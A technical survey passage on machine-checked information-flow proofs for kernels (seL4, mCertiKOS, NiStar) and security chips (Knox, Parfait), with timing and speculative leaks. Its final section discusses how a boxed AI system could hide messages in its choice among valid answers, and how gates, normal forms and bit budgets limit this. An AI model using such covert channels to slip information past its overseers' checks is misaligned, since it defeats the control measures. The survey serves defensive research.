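Symbolic Software attributes two of the three errors to constants copied from neighbouring functions. The dispute is about mistakes rather than sabotage, but a hostile author could use the same weaknesses. If the build accepts a module's proof unchecked, the module can do things the specification forbids, so the author doesn't need to find a gap in the specification. The vericoding benchmark rejects proofs that use such shortcuts. A customer who receives a verified library can check for them by running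 every proof with nothing skipped and identifying which modules have no proof.

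## What an information-flow proof cost: seL4 and other verified kernels

A kernel is the core of an operating system. It divides processor time and memory among the running programs, passes messages between them and stops each from reading the others' memory. But programs can still learn about each other from the kernel's behaviour. Suppose the kernel always allocates the lowest-numbered free page (a fixed-size block) of memory and returns its number to the program. The number depends on how many pages other programs have taken, so one program can signal to another by taking more or fewer. Keeping programs apart is therefore a noninterference requirement, with exceptions for any communication that a policy allows.

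seL4 is a microkernel, which provides only the most basic services, and consists of 8,830 lines of C. Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, in *seL4* (2013), gave a machine-checked proof that this code controls the flow of information between programs. As far as they knew, nobody had completed such a proof for the code of a general-purpose microkernel before. Two years earlier, Klein, Murray and colleagues, in *Provable Security*, had complained that people considered security proofs infeasible even for systems designed for security from the start.

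Murray and colleagues assume that all programs running after start-up are hostile, cooperate with each other, and know the kernel's code. They don't treat the kernel's developers as hostile. But the theorem applies to the code regardless of who wrote it, so it also limits what a hostile developer could hide in the parts it covers.

### Two person-years to make the specification stricter

The team already had a functional specification of seL4 and a proof that the C code refines it (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2009). That proof took about 25 person-years. Since the specification is far simpler than the code, the plan was to prove noninterference for the specification and use the refinement proof to extend the result to the C code.

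This works only with the strict form of noninterference, which refinement preserves. Murray, Matichuk and colleagues explain in *Noninterference for Operating System Kernels*, an earlier paper on the project, that a specification meeting this form can leave open only details that programs can't observe.

seL4's specification left more open than that. In several places, the kernel made a visible choice using data in its own memory that the specification didn't mention, so the specification simply allowed any of the possible results. When they wrote the earlier paper, Murray and colleagues had proved confidentiality for 98% of the specification's functions in under 15 person-months. The remaining functions were too vague for a proof, because the open choice could stand for a secret.

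The team rewrote these parts to describe how the kernel chooses, then redid the earlier proofs for the new specification. Making the specification more deterministic took about 23 person-months. The specification still leaves some choices open, such as how the kernel matches two internal sets of identifiers for address spaces, because programs never see that choice.

Apart from adding a new scheduler, Murray and colleagues made only one minor change to the C code, to simplify the verification. Most of the 23 person-months therefore went into ruling out other kernels that the old specification would have accepted. A hostile author could have delivered one of those kernels with a valid proof of correctness.

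### A timetable that no program can influence

seL4's original scheduler chose what to run next by priority. A program could signal to another by keeping the processor busy or leaving it free, so the team added a scheduler that divides programs into partitions and runs the partitions in a fixed order for fixed times. For example, partition A might always get three ticks of the timer and partition B two. Within its own time, a partition can still schedule its programs by priority. If A has nothing to run, the processor idles until A's three ticks are over. The change took only about two person-months, but the idle time is a continuing cost.

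The team derived the information-flow policy from access rights that seL4 already enforced. A program can use a kernel object only if it holds a capability, which combines a reference to the object with a set of rights. Suppose B may read one of A's pages, and A may send notifications to B. The derivation has two steps:

1. List what each partition can learn about directly. A can learn about itself, while B can learn about itself and A.
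2. Allow a flow from one partition to another if the first can affect anything on the second's list. A can affect both items on B's list, but B can't affect A, so information may flow only from A to B.

The scheduler may send information to every partition, since a partition can detect when it is running. But no partition may send information to the scheduler, which could otherwise relay it to the others.

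A policy can also allow A to inform B and B to inform C without allowing A to inform C directly. This suits a program that may send data to the network only through an encryption program. Sigurbjarnarson, Nelson and colleagues explain in *A note on verifying information flow control systems with Nickel* (2019) that practical systems generally need such exceptions, because otherwise information flows in only one direction and nobody can get results out.

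The theorem compares two states of the system that agree on the scheduler's data and on every partition that the policy allows to influence partition p over the next n steps. After n steps from either state, p must look the same. A step is everything a partition does between two timer ticks, or the scheduler's work at a tick. The team had to prove a condition only for single steps, because applying it repeatedly covers any number of steps. The theorem doesn't treat the number of steps other partitions have taken as secret, because the timetable already makes it public.

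### Leaks in ordinary kernel services

Most system calls read only data that the calling partition may see, and the team could largely automate the proofs for these calls. One-way messages were harder because the kernel has to read the state of the receiving end to deliver them, and that state must stay hidden from the sender. Working mostly by hand, the team compared every state the receiving end could be in and showed that the sender sees the same result each time. This was among the most difficult work in the project.

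Deleting a capability could leak information between partitions, which nobody on the team had explicitly considered. seL4 deletes an object when the last capability to it is deleted, so the effect of deleting a capability depends on whether another partition still holds one. Murray and colleagues left the code unchanged and instead required that, at start-up, a copy of every capability that crosses a partition boundary be placed in a container that no partition can reach. A partition can then never delete the last copy, so nobody can remove a communication channel between partitions while the system runs.

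Interrupts, the signals devices send when they need the processor to respond, also leaked information, because the kernel doesn't keep one partition's interrupts from affecting another. The team again changed the conditions of use instead of the code, requiring the system to disable all interrupts except the timer's and programs to check their devices repeatedly for new data. Murray and colleagues note that this is common in kernels built to separate programs.

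### The bill

With noninterference proved for the specification, the theorem for the C code followed from the existing refinement proof.

| Work on seL4 | Effort |
|---|---|
| Original proof that the C code meets the specification | about 25 person-years |
| Earlier proof that programs change only what their capabilities allow | 10 person-months |
| Partition scheduler | about 2 person-months |
| Making the specification more deterministic | about 23 person-months |
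| Information-flow proofs | about 26 person-months |

The last three items add up to 51 person-months over 21 months, about a sixth of the effort for the original proof. The information-flow proofs are 27,756 lines long, roughly three lines for every line of C, not counting the repairs to earlier proofs. Murray and colleagues estimate that proving the result directly on the C code would have taken more than 25 person-years, even with the 10-month proof already complete.

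Somebody starting without a correctness proof can't expect to finish the information-flow proofs in only 51 person-months. These proofs also reuse many facts from the original project, such as rules that always hold for the kernel's data.

### What the proof leaves out

Murray and colleagues assume that several things outside the proof are correct:

- the compiler and linker, the hardware, 450 lines of assembly code and the code that starts the kernel;
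- the initial configuration, including the extra copies of capabilities;
- the devices, which must not write to memory directly or give partitions another way to communicate.

The proof also covers only single-processor systems. Klein, Andronick and colleagues later reported a proof that the kernel's binary correctly implements its C code, which removes much of the need to trust the compiler.

Timing is the largest exclusion from the proof. The model counts timer ticks but has no finer clock. Murray and colleagues know of timing channels in seL4. A partition can overrun its time by making a system call just before a switch, because the kernel may finish the call before switching. Partitions also share caches, small fast memories whose contents affect how long later operations take. The kernel could refuse system calls near the end of a partition's time, or empty the caches at every switch,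 but both reduce performance. The team leaves the choice of whether to use these measures to whoever deploys the system.

A hostile kernel author could use this gap to leak another partition's secrets through delays, as in Jaeger and Hardin's login manager, and the proof would still hold.

The model can also omit parts of the hardware that store data. Murray and colleagues give the example of moving seL4 to a processor with extra registers. If the kernel never read these registers and didn't clear them between partitions, one partition could leave data there for the next to read, and the proof might not detect it.

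### A leftover address and a telling process number

Costanzo, Shao and Gu found a similar leak in a real kernel. In *End-to-End Verification of Information-Flow Security for C and Assembly Programs* (2016), they verified mCertiKOS, a version of the CertiKOS kernel with about 3,000 lines of C and 354 lines of assembly. When a program uses a memory address that has no page mapped to it, an x86 processor stores the address in a register called CR2. mCertiKOS didn't save or clear CR2 when it switched to another process (a running program), so the next process could learn something about that address. They fixed this with one line of assembly that sets CR2 to zero. They argue that seL4's proof would not cover such details because its model of the machine is too abstract.

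They also found a leak in the way mCertiKOS numbered new processes. It always chose the lowest unused number. Suppose Alice starts a process and gets number 5, lets other programs run, then starts another and gets 9. She can infer that the others started three processes, so another program could send her a number by starting that many. The rule leaves the implementer no choice, but even when a specification is deterministic, the one result it permits can still depend on a secret.

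The repaired kernel gives each process its own block of numbers for its children. If every process may have at most m children, process i's next child gets number i × m + c + 1, where c is the number of children it already has. With m = 3, process 1's children can only be numbered 4, 5 or 6, and process 2's only 7, 8 or 9. The drawback is that no process can have more than m children.

Costanzo and colleagues stated their theorem in terms of what each process may observe, including its own output, the contents of its memory and its remaining memory allowance. They left out the physical location of its memory, which depends on what other processes have taken. The security work took 6,285 lines of Coq, 960 of them for one operation that hands the processor to another process. The verified version forbids direct communication between processes. Its model also omits an instruction that reads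 the processor's clock, which programs could use to find out how long others have run.

### An interface that leaks in every correct program

*Nickel* (2018), by Sigurbjarnarson, Nelson and colleagues, presents a tool that checks the specification itself for leaks. The developer describes each operation and the permitted flows, and the automatic solver Z3 checks noninterference. If the check fails, the tool produces a counterexample, which may show a leak or may mean that the proof needs better supporting rules.

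One of the leaks they closed came from HiStar, a research operating system that attaches labels to programs and data to control who may learn what. In HiStar, objects such as pages of data sit in containers. Suppose Tom may write to a container but not to an object in it, and Uma may read the object but must not receive information from Tom. The old and new rules for deleting the object are:

| | Condition for Tom to delete the object |
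|---|---|
| HiStar | Tom may write to the container |
| NiStar, the new kernel | Tom may write to the container and to the object |

Under HiStar's rule, Tom can send Uma a 1 by deleting the object or a 0 by leaving it, and Uma reads the bit by checking whether the object still exists. Every correct implementation of the rule has this leak, so a proof of correctness would guarantee that the leak works.

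Under the new rule, Tom can't delete this object. Whenever he can delete an object that Uma can read, the labels already allow information to flow from him to her, because he could have written his message in the object. But the rule may leave some objects that nobody can delete. Sigurbjarnarson and colleagues leave that problem to software outside the kernel, such as a trusted clean-up program, and limit how much memory each container can use.

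They also compared NiStar's scheduler with an ordinary one that gives each process an equal turn. One program recorded how long it waited between turns while another repeatedly started and stopped 30 processes. The waits varied with the other program's activity under the ordinary scheduler but stayed constant under NiStar's. When the researchers put the ordinary scheduler into the specification, the tool reported the leak.

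Nickel doesn't accept specifications with open choices. If an operation returns "any free page", the developer must either let the calling program choose the page, specify exactly how the kernel chooses it, or hide page numbers from programs. NiStar's specification states how the kernel chooses. NiKOS, a smaller kernel that the same researchers modelled on mCertiKOS, hides the page numbers.

### Comparing the effort

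| | seL4 | mCertiKOS | NiStar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the kernel | 8,830 lines of C | about 3,000 lines of C and 354 of assembly | 3,155 lines |
| What the theorem restricts | what a partition can learn about others' data | what a process can learn about others' data | how other threads' actions can affect a thread's results |
| Level the proof reaches | C code | a model of x86 assembly | the compiler's intermediate code |
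| Information-flow work | 51 person-months, with 27,756 lines of proof | 6,285 lines of Coq | six weeks for one person, with 716 lines of supporting rules |
| Important exclusions | timing, assembly code, start-up code | timing, communication between processes | timing, several processors, start-up code |

Six weeks is a short time to write NiStar's specification and prove that the code meets it, but that figure excludes the work on the tool, which builds on an earlier project. The researchers also designed NiStar for automatic checking, for example by fixing the sizes of its objects, while the seL4 team started with a finished kernel. People who rely on NiStar's result have to trust Z3, whereas Isabelle and Coq pass every proof through a small checker.

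The method was quick on smaller systems too. One researcher spent two weeks on NiKOS and one week on the communication rules of ARINC 653, a standard for aircraft software. The ARINC check found three leaks that other researchers had already reported, including identifiers shared between partitions and error codes that revealed information.

Two other projects proved noninterference across different boundaries. Ironclad Apps (2014) proves a form of it between the inputs and outputs of whole applications, down to the assembly code. Costanzo and colleagues point out that this proof relies on Dafny, Z3 and a trusted translator that turns high-level specifications into statements about assembly. If the translator makes a mistake, the proof may guarantee something other than what the developers intended. Komodo (2017) proves noninterference for enclaves, protected areas where a program can run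 without trusting the operating system.

### What AI makes cheaper

Bursuc and colleagues' results show that language models have become much better at writing proofs, especially in Dafny. They are less reliable in Rocq, where the model Yang and colleagues tested often failed to find proofs even for small programs.

Neither study measures how much work a model would save on a kernel, but seL4's figures allow a rough estimate. If a model had written the information-flow proofs without human help, the human effort would have fallen from 51 person-months to 25. It might have fallen further, because the 23 person-months spent on the specification seem to include repairing older proofs.

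NiStar gives a better idea of what work remains when a solver does most of the proving. The solver, Z3, checked the whole kernel in 72 minutes. The researchers spent two months trying different definitions of noninterference before settling on one. After that, the slowest part of the verification was working out which parts of the system each program could observe.

A customer could safely give some of this remaining work to a model, even one that might be hostile. In Nickel, the description of what each program can observe only helps the solver find a proof. A wrong description makes the check fail, but can't make a leaking kernel pass. The same is true of the other supporting rules. In seL4 and mCertiKOS, by contrast, what a partition or process may observe is part of the theorem. If a hostile author added another process's password to mCertiKOS's list of what Alice may see, a kernel that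 showed her the password could still have a valid proof.

A policy written for Nickel needs the same care. The one for NiKOS is 14 lines long and permits three kinds of flow: from the scheduler to any process, from any process to the scheduler, and from a process to itself. A hostile author could add a fourth that lets process 5 send information to every other process. The original kernel would still pass, because Sigurbjarnarson and colleagues prove that a system that satisfies one policy also satisfies any policy that permits more, but a kernel that leaked process 5's secrets would pass too. Even the original 14 lines allow two processes to communicate through the scheduler.

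## Security chips proved to leak no more than their specification

The proofs for seL4 and mCertiKOS don't cover timing, and neither does any other proof that covers only a program's outputs. Lau (2026), in *Foundational Verification of Hardware Against Timing-Channel-Aware Contracts*, recounts that in 1996 Kocher showed how to recover RSA keys by measuring how long the operations took.

Researchers have proved that some small hardware security modules (HSMs) leak no more than their specifications allow. An HSM stores secrets and performs a few operations with them, so that an intruder who takes over the computer it serves still can't read the secrets. Certificate authorities keep their signing keys in HSMs, and an iPhone uses a similar chip to limit guesses at its passcode. *Verifying Hardware Security Modules with Information-Preserving Refinement* (Athalye, Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2022)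 presents Knox, a framework for proving that an HSM reveals no more than a short functional specification does, whatever signals an attacker sends it.

### An emulator that can only call the specification

One of the devices stores a secret behind a PIN. In simplified form, its specification has two operations, neither of which returns the PIN. "Store" saves a secret and a PIN and sets the count of wrong guesses to zero. "Retrieve" takes a guess and refuses it if the count has reached ten. Otherwise, a correct guess returns the secret and resets the count, while a wrong one returns an error and adds one to the count.

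Information-preserving refinement, the property that Knox proves, relates this specification to three other things:

- The circuit, including the software it runs. In every clock cycle, an attacker may set its two input wires and read its two output wires.
- The driver, which translates each operation into signals on the wires, for example by sending the PIN one bit at a time. An honest computer follows the driver, but an attacker need not.
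- The emulator, which works in the opposite direction. It receives whatever signals the attacker sends and has to produce the circuit's output signals, cycle by cycle. It can call the operations in the specification, but it has no access to the stored PIN or secret.

To pass, the device must return the right results when a computer follows the driver. Somebody must also be able to write an emulator that nobody can distinguish from the circuit, even by switching between the driver's operations and arbitrary signals. Any attack on the device is then also an attack on the specification, because the attacker could run the emulator instead. The wires therefore can't reveal a PIN that the specification protects.

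In practice, the emulator runs a second copy of the circuit with dummy data in its permanent memory. It can use the real software, which the definition treats as public. After the copy compares the guess with its dummy PIN, the emulator reads the guess from the copy's memory, calls "retrieve", and puts the true result into the copy. The developer must then prove that the copy and the real circuit produce the same signals in every cycle.

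The emulator must also run in a reasonable time. Otherwise, an emulator for a signing device could obtain the public key, compute the private key from it over an astronomically long time, and then reproduce any leak of the private key. Knox doesn't check the running time, so a person has to do so by reading the emulator's code. The emulators that Athalye and colleagues wrote do roughly as much work per cycle as the circuit.

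### A PIN check that stops too early

Suppose the device compares the PIN with a guess digit by digit and stops at the first difference. If the guess is 4052, a device with the PIN 9999 stops after one comparison, while a device with the PIN 4071 stops after three and answers slightly later. The specification returns only "incorrect PIN" in both cases. The emulator receives the same signals and the same answer for both devices, so it can't determine which delay to reproduce. It could try other guesses to find the PIN, but each wrong guess would raise the count in the specification above the count in the device. No emulator can match both devices, so the proof fails.

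This leak helps an attacker even though the device limits guesses. With a four-digit PIN, ten blind guesses succeed 0.1% of the time. If the delay shows how many leading digits are correct, the attacker can find the digits one at a time, and succeeds if this takes at most nine wrong guesses across all four digits. That is true for 715 of the 10,000 PINs, or about 7%.

Knox also revealed a subtler fault in the researchers' own code, which compared the PINs in constant time but then branched on the result. After a correct guess, the device reset its count of wrong guesses slightly sooner than it increased the count after a wrong one. An attacker could try every PIN and cut the power each time between those two moments. The device would never count the wrong guesses, and the correct one would reset the count to zero, giving the attacker a new set of ordinary guesses.

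The code returned correct answers, and it left the device in a valid state if the power failed. But no emulator can match its behavior. If the emulator has already called "retrieve" when the power fails, a wrong guess has raised the count in the specification but not in the device. If the emulator hasn't yet called "retrieve", a correct guess has reset the count in the device but not in the specification.

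Plain noninterference would need an exception here, as with the login prompt, because the output wires have to carry the secret after a correct guess. Information-preserving refinement uses the specification as the exception, so the device may reveal only what its operations return. The property also protects earlier inputs. For example, a password-hashing device can't reveal a password submitted before the attack, because no operation returns it.

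### From PIN checks to digital signatures

Knox analyses software and hardware together as one circuit, which was too slow for public-key cryptography. In *Modular Verification of Secure and Leakage-Free Systems*, Athalye, Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues (2024) divided the work in a second framework, Parfait, which has five levels: the specification, a program in a language designed for proofs, C, assembly, and the circuit. They proved that if each level reveals no more than the one above it, the circuit reveals no more than the specification. Ordinary refinement also works in steps, but any step can lose secrecy. *A Case Study in Information Flow Refinement for Low Level Systems* (2022) applies a similar rule to a kernel that separates programs, requiring that no refinement step let an observer learn anything the abstract model does not already reveal.

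| Device | Specification (lines) | Software (lines) | Hardware (lines) | Proof (lines) | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIN-protected backup (Knox) | 32 | 190 | 2,670 | 470 | 3.6 hours |
| Password hasher (Knox) | 5 | 240 | 3,020 | 650 | 1.3 hours |
| One-time login codes (Knox) | 10 | 360 | 2,950 | 830 | 52 minutes |
| Certificate signer (Parfait) | 40 | 2,300 | 13,500 | 810 | 80 hours |
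| Password hasher (Parfait) | 30 | 1,000 | 13,500 | 510 | 6 minutes |

The specification figures leave out the definitions of standard algorithms, and the Parfait proofs reuse proofs from HACL\*, the verified cryptographic library. Both Parfait devices in the table use Ibex, an openly available processor that was not designed with verification in mind. The researchers also verified both applications on a simpler processor. Switching processors took two hours of work and ten new lines of proof, although checking the signer again took 100 hours of computing. Writing and verifying the password hasher also took two hours, after the researchers had built the framework and verified the signer.

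The proofs exposed leaks that testers could easily have missed. In Knox's password hasher, a small delay revealed whether the device had performed an odd or even number of operations. The login-code device calculates a number and outputs only its last six digits, but the time taken by the instruction that extracted them depended on the whole number.

The signer's specification also prevents the signing program from leaking its key through its choice of a random number. It requires the program to calculate this number from a counter and a second secret key, so each request has only one permitted signature. The proof covers the code that calculates the number, so nobody has to examine signatures to check how it was chosen. The user supplies both keys when setting up the device. The second key must also stay secret, because anyone who can calculate the number can recover the signing key.

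Knox and Parfait require deterministic specifications, so they don't support devices that contain a true random number generator. Zhao (2024) extends the definition to such devices.

Meeting the proofs' requirements slows the devices down. The changes needed for verification made Knox's login-code device 14% slower, at 0.83 milliseconds per code. Parfait's signer is slow mostly because it uses a verified compiler. It produces 1.1 signatures per second, compared with 8.1 for the same program built with an ordinary compiler and 12.5 and 13.7 for two commercial hardware security modules.

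### What the proof leaves outside

These proofs assume an attacker who controls the wires from a remote computer. They do not cover someone who holds the device and measures its power use, temperature or electromagnetic radiation, or tampers with the chip. A hostile author could therefore make the device use more power when a key bit is 1, as long as the signals on the wires stayed the same.

The proof applies to the Verilog description of the circuit, not to the finished chip, so it can't rule out a Trojan that a factory adds later. It does cover a Trojan like Fern's that puts the key on an output while nobody is reading it, because the emulator has to match that output in every cycle.

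Athalye and colleagues also have to trust several tools, including the solver Z3, the verified compiler and the software that translates Verilog into logic. Pen-and-paper arguments connect the machine-checked parts of the Parfait proof. Parfait supports only fairly simple processors, and the researchers say that fast ones, such as those from Intel and AMD, would need new techniques.

### Constant-time code and what it assumes

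Parfait checks one program on one circuit. Most cryptographic programmers need code that runs safely on many processors, so they follow rules known as constant-time programming. The code must not branch on a secret, use a secret to choose a memory address, or pass a secret to an instruction whose running time depends on its operands. For example, if a number is invalid, Parfait's signer computes a signature anyway and then overwrites it with zeros, instead of stopping with an error, so that valid and invalid numbers take the same time.

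Whether an operation leaks secrets can depend on the processor. HACL\* assumes that multiplication reveals nothing about its operands, but on the ARM Cortex-M3 the time a multiplication takes depends on them. The same library can therefore leak a secret on one chip but not on another. Lau notes that the instruction set, the usual description of a processor for programmers, deliberately leaves timing unspecified so that hardware designers can make programs run faster.

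Leakage contracts fill this gap by specifying what a processor may leak. Reineke expresses the constant-time rules as a contract under which every branch, every memory address and the operands of variable-time instructions may leak. If a program is secure under a contract and a processor satisfies that contract, the program is secure on that processor. Verifying ten programs for five processors then takes 15 proofs instead of 50.

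A contract is a specification too, and it can permit more leakage than the hardware needs. In Reineke's simple processor, the time a division takes shows only whether the divisor is 0 or 1, but the contract allows it to reveal the whole divisor. A hostile designer could make the delay depend on every bit of the divisor and still satisfy the contract. A program proved secure under the contract would be safe, because it never divides by a secret, but other programs might not be. A narrower contract could rule out this change by allowing a division to reveal only whether the divisor is 0 or 1.

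### A contract that omitted speculation

The more serious problem is a contract that omits a channel. Processors save time by predicting which way a branch will go and running the next instructions before the branch condition is computed. If the prediction was wrong, the processor cancels the results, but the data those instructions read may stay in the cache. Reineke explains that the constant-time contract didn't account for this, so modern processors violate it. Spectre, made public in 2018, is the best-known attack that exploits the violation.

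Fabian, Guarnieri and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting speculative leaks with compositional semantics*, use this example:

```
if (y < size)
    temp &= B[A[y] * 512]
```

The program reads entry y of array A only if y is within the array. But if an attacker supplies a larger y and the processor wrongly predicts that it will pass this check, the processor reads a secret from beyond the end of A. It then multiplies the secret by 512 and reads that position of array B, so if the secret is 7, it reads position 3,584. The processor cancels both reads, but that part of B stays in the cache. The attacker times reads from B, finds that position 3,584 is unusually fast, and divides by 512 to get the secret.

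Fabian and colleagues define a condition called speculative non-interference. A program meets it if an observer who sees the program's branches and memory addresses can tell two starting states apart with speculation only when the observer could also do so without speculation. Since manufacturers often don't document how their processors predict, the researchers assume that every prediction is wrong, which reveals the most to the observer. Their tool, Spectector, reports that the program above leaks. It also confirms that a countermeasure in the Clang compiler works here. When y is out of range, the code Clang inserts replaces the second address with one that doesn't depend on the secret.

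The condition covers only leaks that speculative execution adds. Jaeger and Hardin's login manager satisfies it, even though its delay depends on the password, because the program branches on the password in ordinary execution too. The customer therefore has to prove constant-time behaviour separately.

A model of speculation can also be incomplete. Fabian and colleagues give a program that leaks a secret only when the processor both takes the wrong branch and reads a pointer before an earlier instruction has updated it. A tool that models only one of these mistakes finds no leak. The researchers model five forms of speculation and 18 combinations of them, but stress that nobody outside the manufacturers knows exactly what current processors do, and that new ones may behave differently.

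Repair tools have the same weakness. *Automatic and Incremental Repair for Speculative Information Leaks* (Bard, Jacobs and Vizel, 2023) presents CureSpec, a tool that inserts instructions to stop speculation and proves that the result is secure. The proof covers only a given list of instructions that could leak if the processor runs them speculatively. A hostile author who left one off the list could keep the leak and still obtain a valid proof.

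### Checking the processor against its contract

Researchers have proved that three simple open processors, including Ibex, satisfy leakage contracts, and have verified a simple out-of-order design. These methods do not yet scale to complex commercial processors. To test those processors, researchers run pairs of inputs that a contract treats as identical and look for differences in the hardware's behaviour. Reineke reports that such tests found previously unknown speculative leaks in Intel and AMD processors, but testing can't show that none remain.

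ARM, Intel and the RISC-V community now list instructions whose timing is guaranteed not to depend on the data they process. On ARM and Intel processors, software has to switch this guarantee on. The guarantees don't rule out timing differences caused by speculation. How to express the guarantees precisely as contracts is still an open question.

Lau's method, Granite, proves that a circuit satisfies a contract and combines this proof with an analysis of the software. The result is one theorem about what the whole system reveals in each cycle, so a mistake in the contract can't make a leaking system pass. Granite leaves the designer some freedom over timing. For a multiplier that finishes early when an operand is zero, the specification requires only that the delay be a fixed function of whether the operands are zero. Jaeger and Hardin's fixed ordering function for the login manager works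 the same way.

Another of Lau's methods, MTIsolation, addresses a gap in the seL4 proof. The method proves that programs sharing a processor behave as if each had its own machine, including in how long they take to run.

### What a hostile author could still do

Suppose a customer orders the login manager as a Knox device, with a specification that lists the accounts in ascending order. A hostile author can no longer use Jaeger and Hardin's password-dependent delay or write the password to the output before the list, because the emulator doesn't have the password, so it can't reproduce either signal.

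A planted message would pass this check, as it does with noninterference. The software's author could vary the pauses between the bytes of a reply to encode a fixed text, and the emulator could reproduce those pauses because it runs the same software. A key written into the code is also unprotected unless the customer includes it in the specification's stored data.

Latent triggers pass verification only if they do something the specification already allows. For example, a strange sequence of signals could make the PIN device overwrite its secret with a new one. The emulator can respond to the same signals by calling "store", so the proof succeeds. An attacker gains little from this, since anyone who controls the wires can call "store" anyway. A sequence that returned the old secret without the PIN would make the proof fail.

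A hostile author could also use delays to reveal anything the specification lets the same caller find out. The login-code device's timing depends on the time of the last request. Athalye and colleagues allow this because one operation returns that time to anyone who asks. Developers can add an operation solely to permit a harmless leak, such as the number of wrong guesses. If a hostile author added one that returned the PIN, the device could leak the PIN through its timing and the proof would still be valid.

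Because Knox accepts only deterministic specifications, someone must choose the order of the accounts before the proof begins. If the hostile author writes the specification and makes the order depend on the password, the emulator gets the leaking list by calling the specification, so the proof succeeds. Athalye and colleagues suggest proving noninterference for the specification to catch such faults. This should be much easier than proving it for the device, since the signer's specification has 40 lines and its implementation has nearly 16,000.

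A version of Knox that accepted "any order" would have to define whether the emulator or the specification sets the order when the emulator calls the specification. If the emulator set it, an order that depended on the password would fail verification, but an order that encoded a planted message would pass. If the specification could set the order based on the password, it could produce the same order as the malicious program, and the original leak would pass too.

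## Removing the freedom: unique answers, normal forms and capacity limits

Knox accepts only specifications that allow one result for each operation, so whoever builds the device cannot choose among results. David Dalrymple, who works on AI systems whose outputs must come with proofs, has proposed a sequence of defences that starts from the same requirement and relaxes it where it is too hard to meet. He imagines an AI system in a sealed "box", with a trusted gate that releases an answer only if its proof is valid. The system might still send messages out through its choice among valid answers.

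### One permitted answer

If only one answer complies, the system can either give it or fail, so its choice carries at most one bit per task, apart from the timing. The login manager's specification could require it to list each account exactly once, in alphabetical order. This allows only one list, because any two lists that qualify must both start with the alphabetically first account, and the same argument applies to the remaining accounts until the lists are shown to be identical.

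This proof needs only the specification, so the customer can attempt it before anybody writes a program. The attempt also exposes mistakes in the specification. In LC0033, the faulty sorting task from the vericoding benchmark, the specification permits both [7] and the empty list as outputs for the input [7], so the proof fails on a list with one element.

In their work on generating secure software automatically, Quinn Dougherty and a co-author consider specifying a program so fully that a language model only searches for the one possible solution. They ask how anyone could make sure that the solution is unique, up to some notion of equivalence. The test that Henniger and colleagues use, which requires any two permitted outputs to be equal, is enough if somebody can complete the proof. The notion of equivalence needs as much care as the proof. If the customer counts all orders of the accounts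 as equivalent, the original login manager also has a unique answer, yet it still leaks the password.

### Converting equivalent answers to one form

When several answers mean the same thing, Dalrymple would have the gate convert each to a normal form, an agreed representative. For example, a system asked for a fraction equal to one half could return 1/2, 2/4, 3/6 and so on, and hide a message of any length in the numerator. If the gate reduces every fraction to lowest terms, the receiver always sees 1/2. For the login manager, the gate would sort the list of accounts. The author's program could then return them in any order, and only the gate's short sorting program would need the stricter proof.

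A normal form that doesn't settle every choice leaves a smaller channel. If the gate sorts accounts by creation date, accounts with the same date may stay in the order the author chose. Ten accounts that form five such pairs can still carry five bits, one per pair. Sorting tied accounts by name closes this channel.

Some answers, such as programs, have no workable normal form. The gate would have to turn any two programs that do the same thing into identical text. Comparing the resulting texts would then decide whether two arbitrary programs are equivalent, which no algorithm can do.

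### Questions put to a hidden solution

For such cases, Dalrymple suggests leaving the solution in the box and letting users ask questions about it. Users must prove that the answer to each question is the same for all equivalent solutions. Suppose the box holds a list of accounts in an unknown order. A user may ask whether Bob has an account or how many accounts there are, because the order doesn't affect the answers. The gate would reject the question "Which account comes first?"

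If the solution is a program that gives advice, the question might be "What should I do next?" Two programs that always give the same advice count as equivalent. The author could have hidden a message in the variable names, but nobody outside reads the code.

The component that answers the questions has to come from somebody else, because a hostile author could make it write the number of accounts sometimes as "10" and sometimes as "ten". If the permitted solutions give different advice, the advice also reveals which one is in the box.

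### A budget in bits

Most practical tasks have many correct solutions that behave differently. For these tasks, Dalrymple would limit the logarithm of the number of solutions, which is the most information the choice among them can carry. He suggests that perhaps two bits a day would be acceptable for outputs that reach people, insecure computers or equipment that synthesises biological sequences.

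How often the author can choose matters more than the number of options. Suppose a specification permits 1,000 behaviours. An author who picks one and delivers the program once can send about 10 bits (log₂ 1,000 ≈ 9.97), however often the customer runs it. If the program can choose again among the 1,000 on every call, it can send about 10 bits per call.

| What the author can choose | Capacity | Time to send a 128-bit key |
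|---|---|---|
| One of 1,000 programs, delivered once | 10 bits in total | impossible |
| One of 1,000 programs, replaced every week | 1.4 bits a day | 13 weeks |
| One of 1,000 answers on every call, with 100 calls a day | 997 bits a day | 13 calls |

The weekly replacement stays within Dalrymple's two bits a day. At the full two bits, the key would take 64 days.

Using this budget requires counting whole behaviours rather than single answers. Suppose only Ann, Bob and Cem can have accounts, and the order in which the program lists them may depend only on which of them do. The program needs an order for all three, with six possibilities, and an order for each of the three pairs, with two possibilities each. That makes 6 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 48 behaviours, or 5.6 bits. A receiver who only ever sees the full list gets at most 2.6 of those bits.

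Limiting the number of permitted behaviours restricts how much information the author can put into the program, but not how much the program can leak when it runs. Suppose a specification permits exactly two programs: one that always sorts the accounts, and Jaeger and Hardin's malicious version. The choice between them carries one bit, but the malicious program leaks a bit of the password on every call. To prevent this, the customer needs noninterference or a limit on the number of possible answers to each call. Even a leak of two bits a day would reveal a 40-bit password in 20 days.

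### Letting certified randomness choose

If there are too many solutions for a tight budget, Dalrymple would have the system choose among them with certified randomness, meaning random numbers that it can neither predict nor influence. With three accounts, the gate could number the six possible orders, roll a die, and require the program to return the order with that number, so that the order carries no message. The gate must not allow rerolls, because the program could keep requesting them until it got an order that encoded a message, as in the biased-ciphertext attack.

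Nobody can number all the solutions to a complicated task. The system would have to learn to draw from them at random, and it might secretly favour some. Dalrymple proposes limiting how far its probabilities may depart from a central distribution over all correct behaviours. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ P(x) log₂ (P(x) / Q(x))

Here P(x) is the probability that the system chooses behaviour x, and Q(x) is the central probability. Suppose Q gives each of two behaviours 50%. The system chooses the first behaviour 60% of the time to signal 1 and 40% of the time to signal 0. In both cases D is 0.6 log₂ 1.2 + 0.4 log₂ 0.8, or about 0.03 bits. No receiver can learn more than that from one output on average, so a 128-bit key would take at least 4,400 outputs. If the system used 99% and 1% instead, each output could carry up to 0.92 bits.

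This is the least developed part of the proposal, and Dalrymple says he has not worked out all the details. Another participant in the same discussion expects the computing time to grow without limit as the permitted leak approaches zero, but thinks it feasible to keep the leak below about one bit per sentence. A text of 1,000 sentences could then still carry up to about 1,000 bits, which is far less than a gigabyte but enough for seven 128-bit keys.

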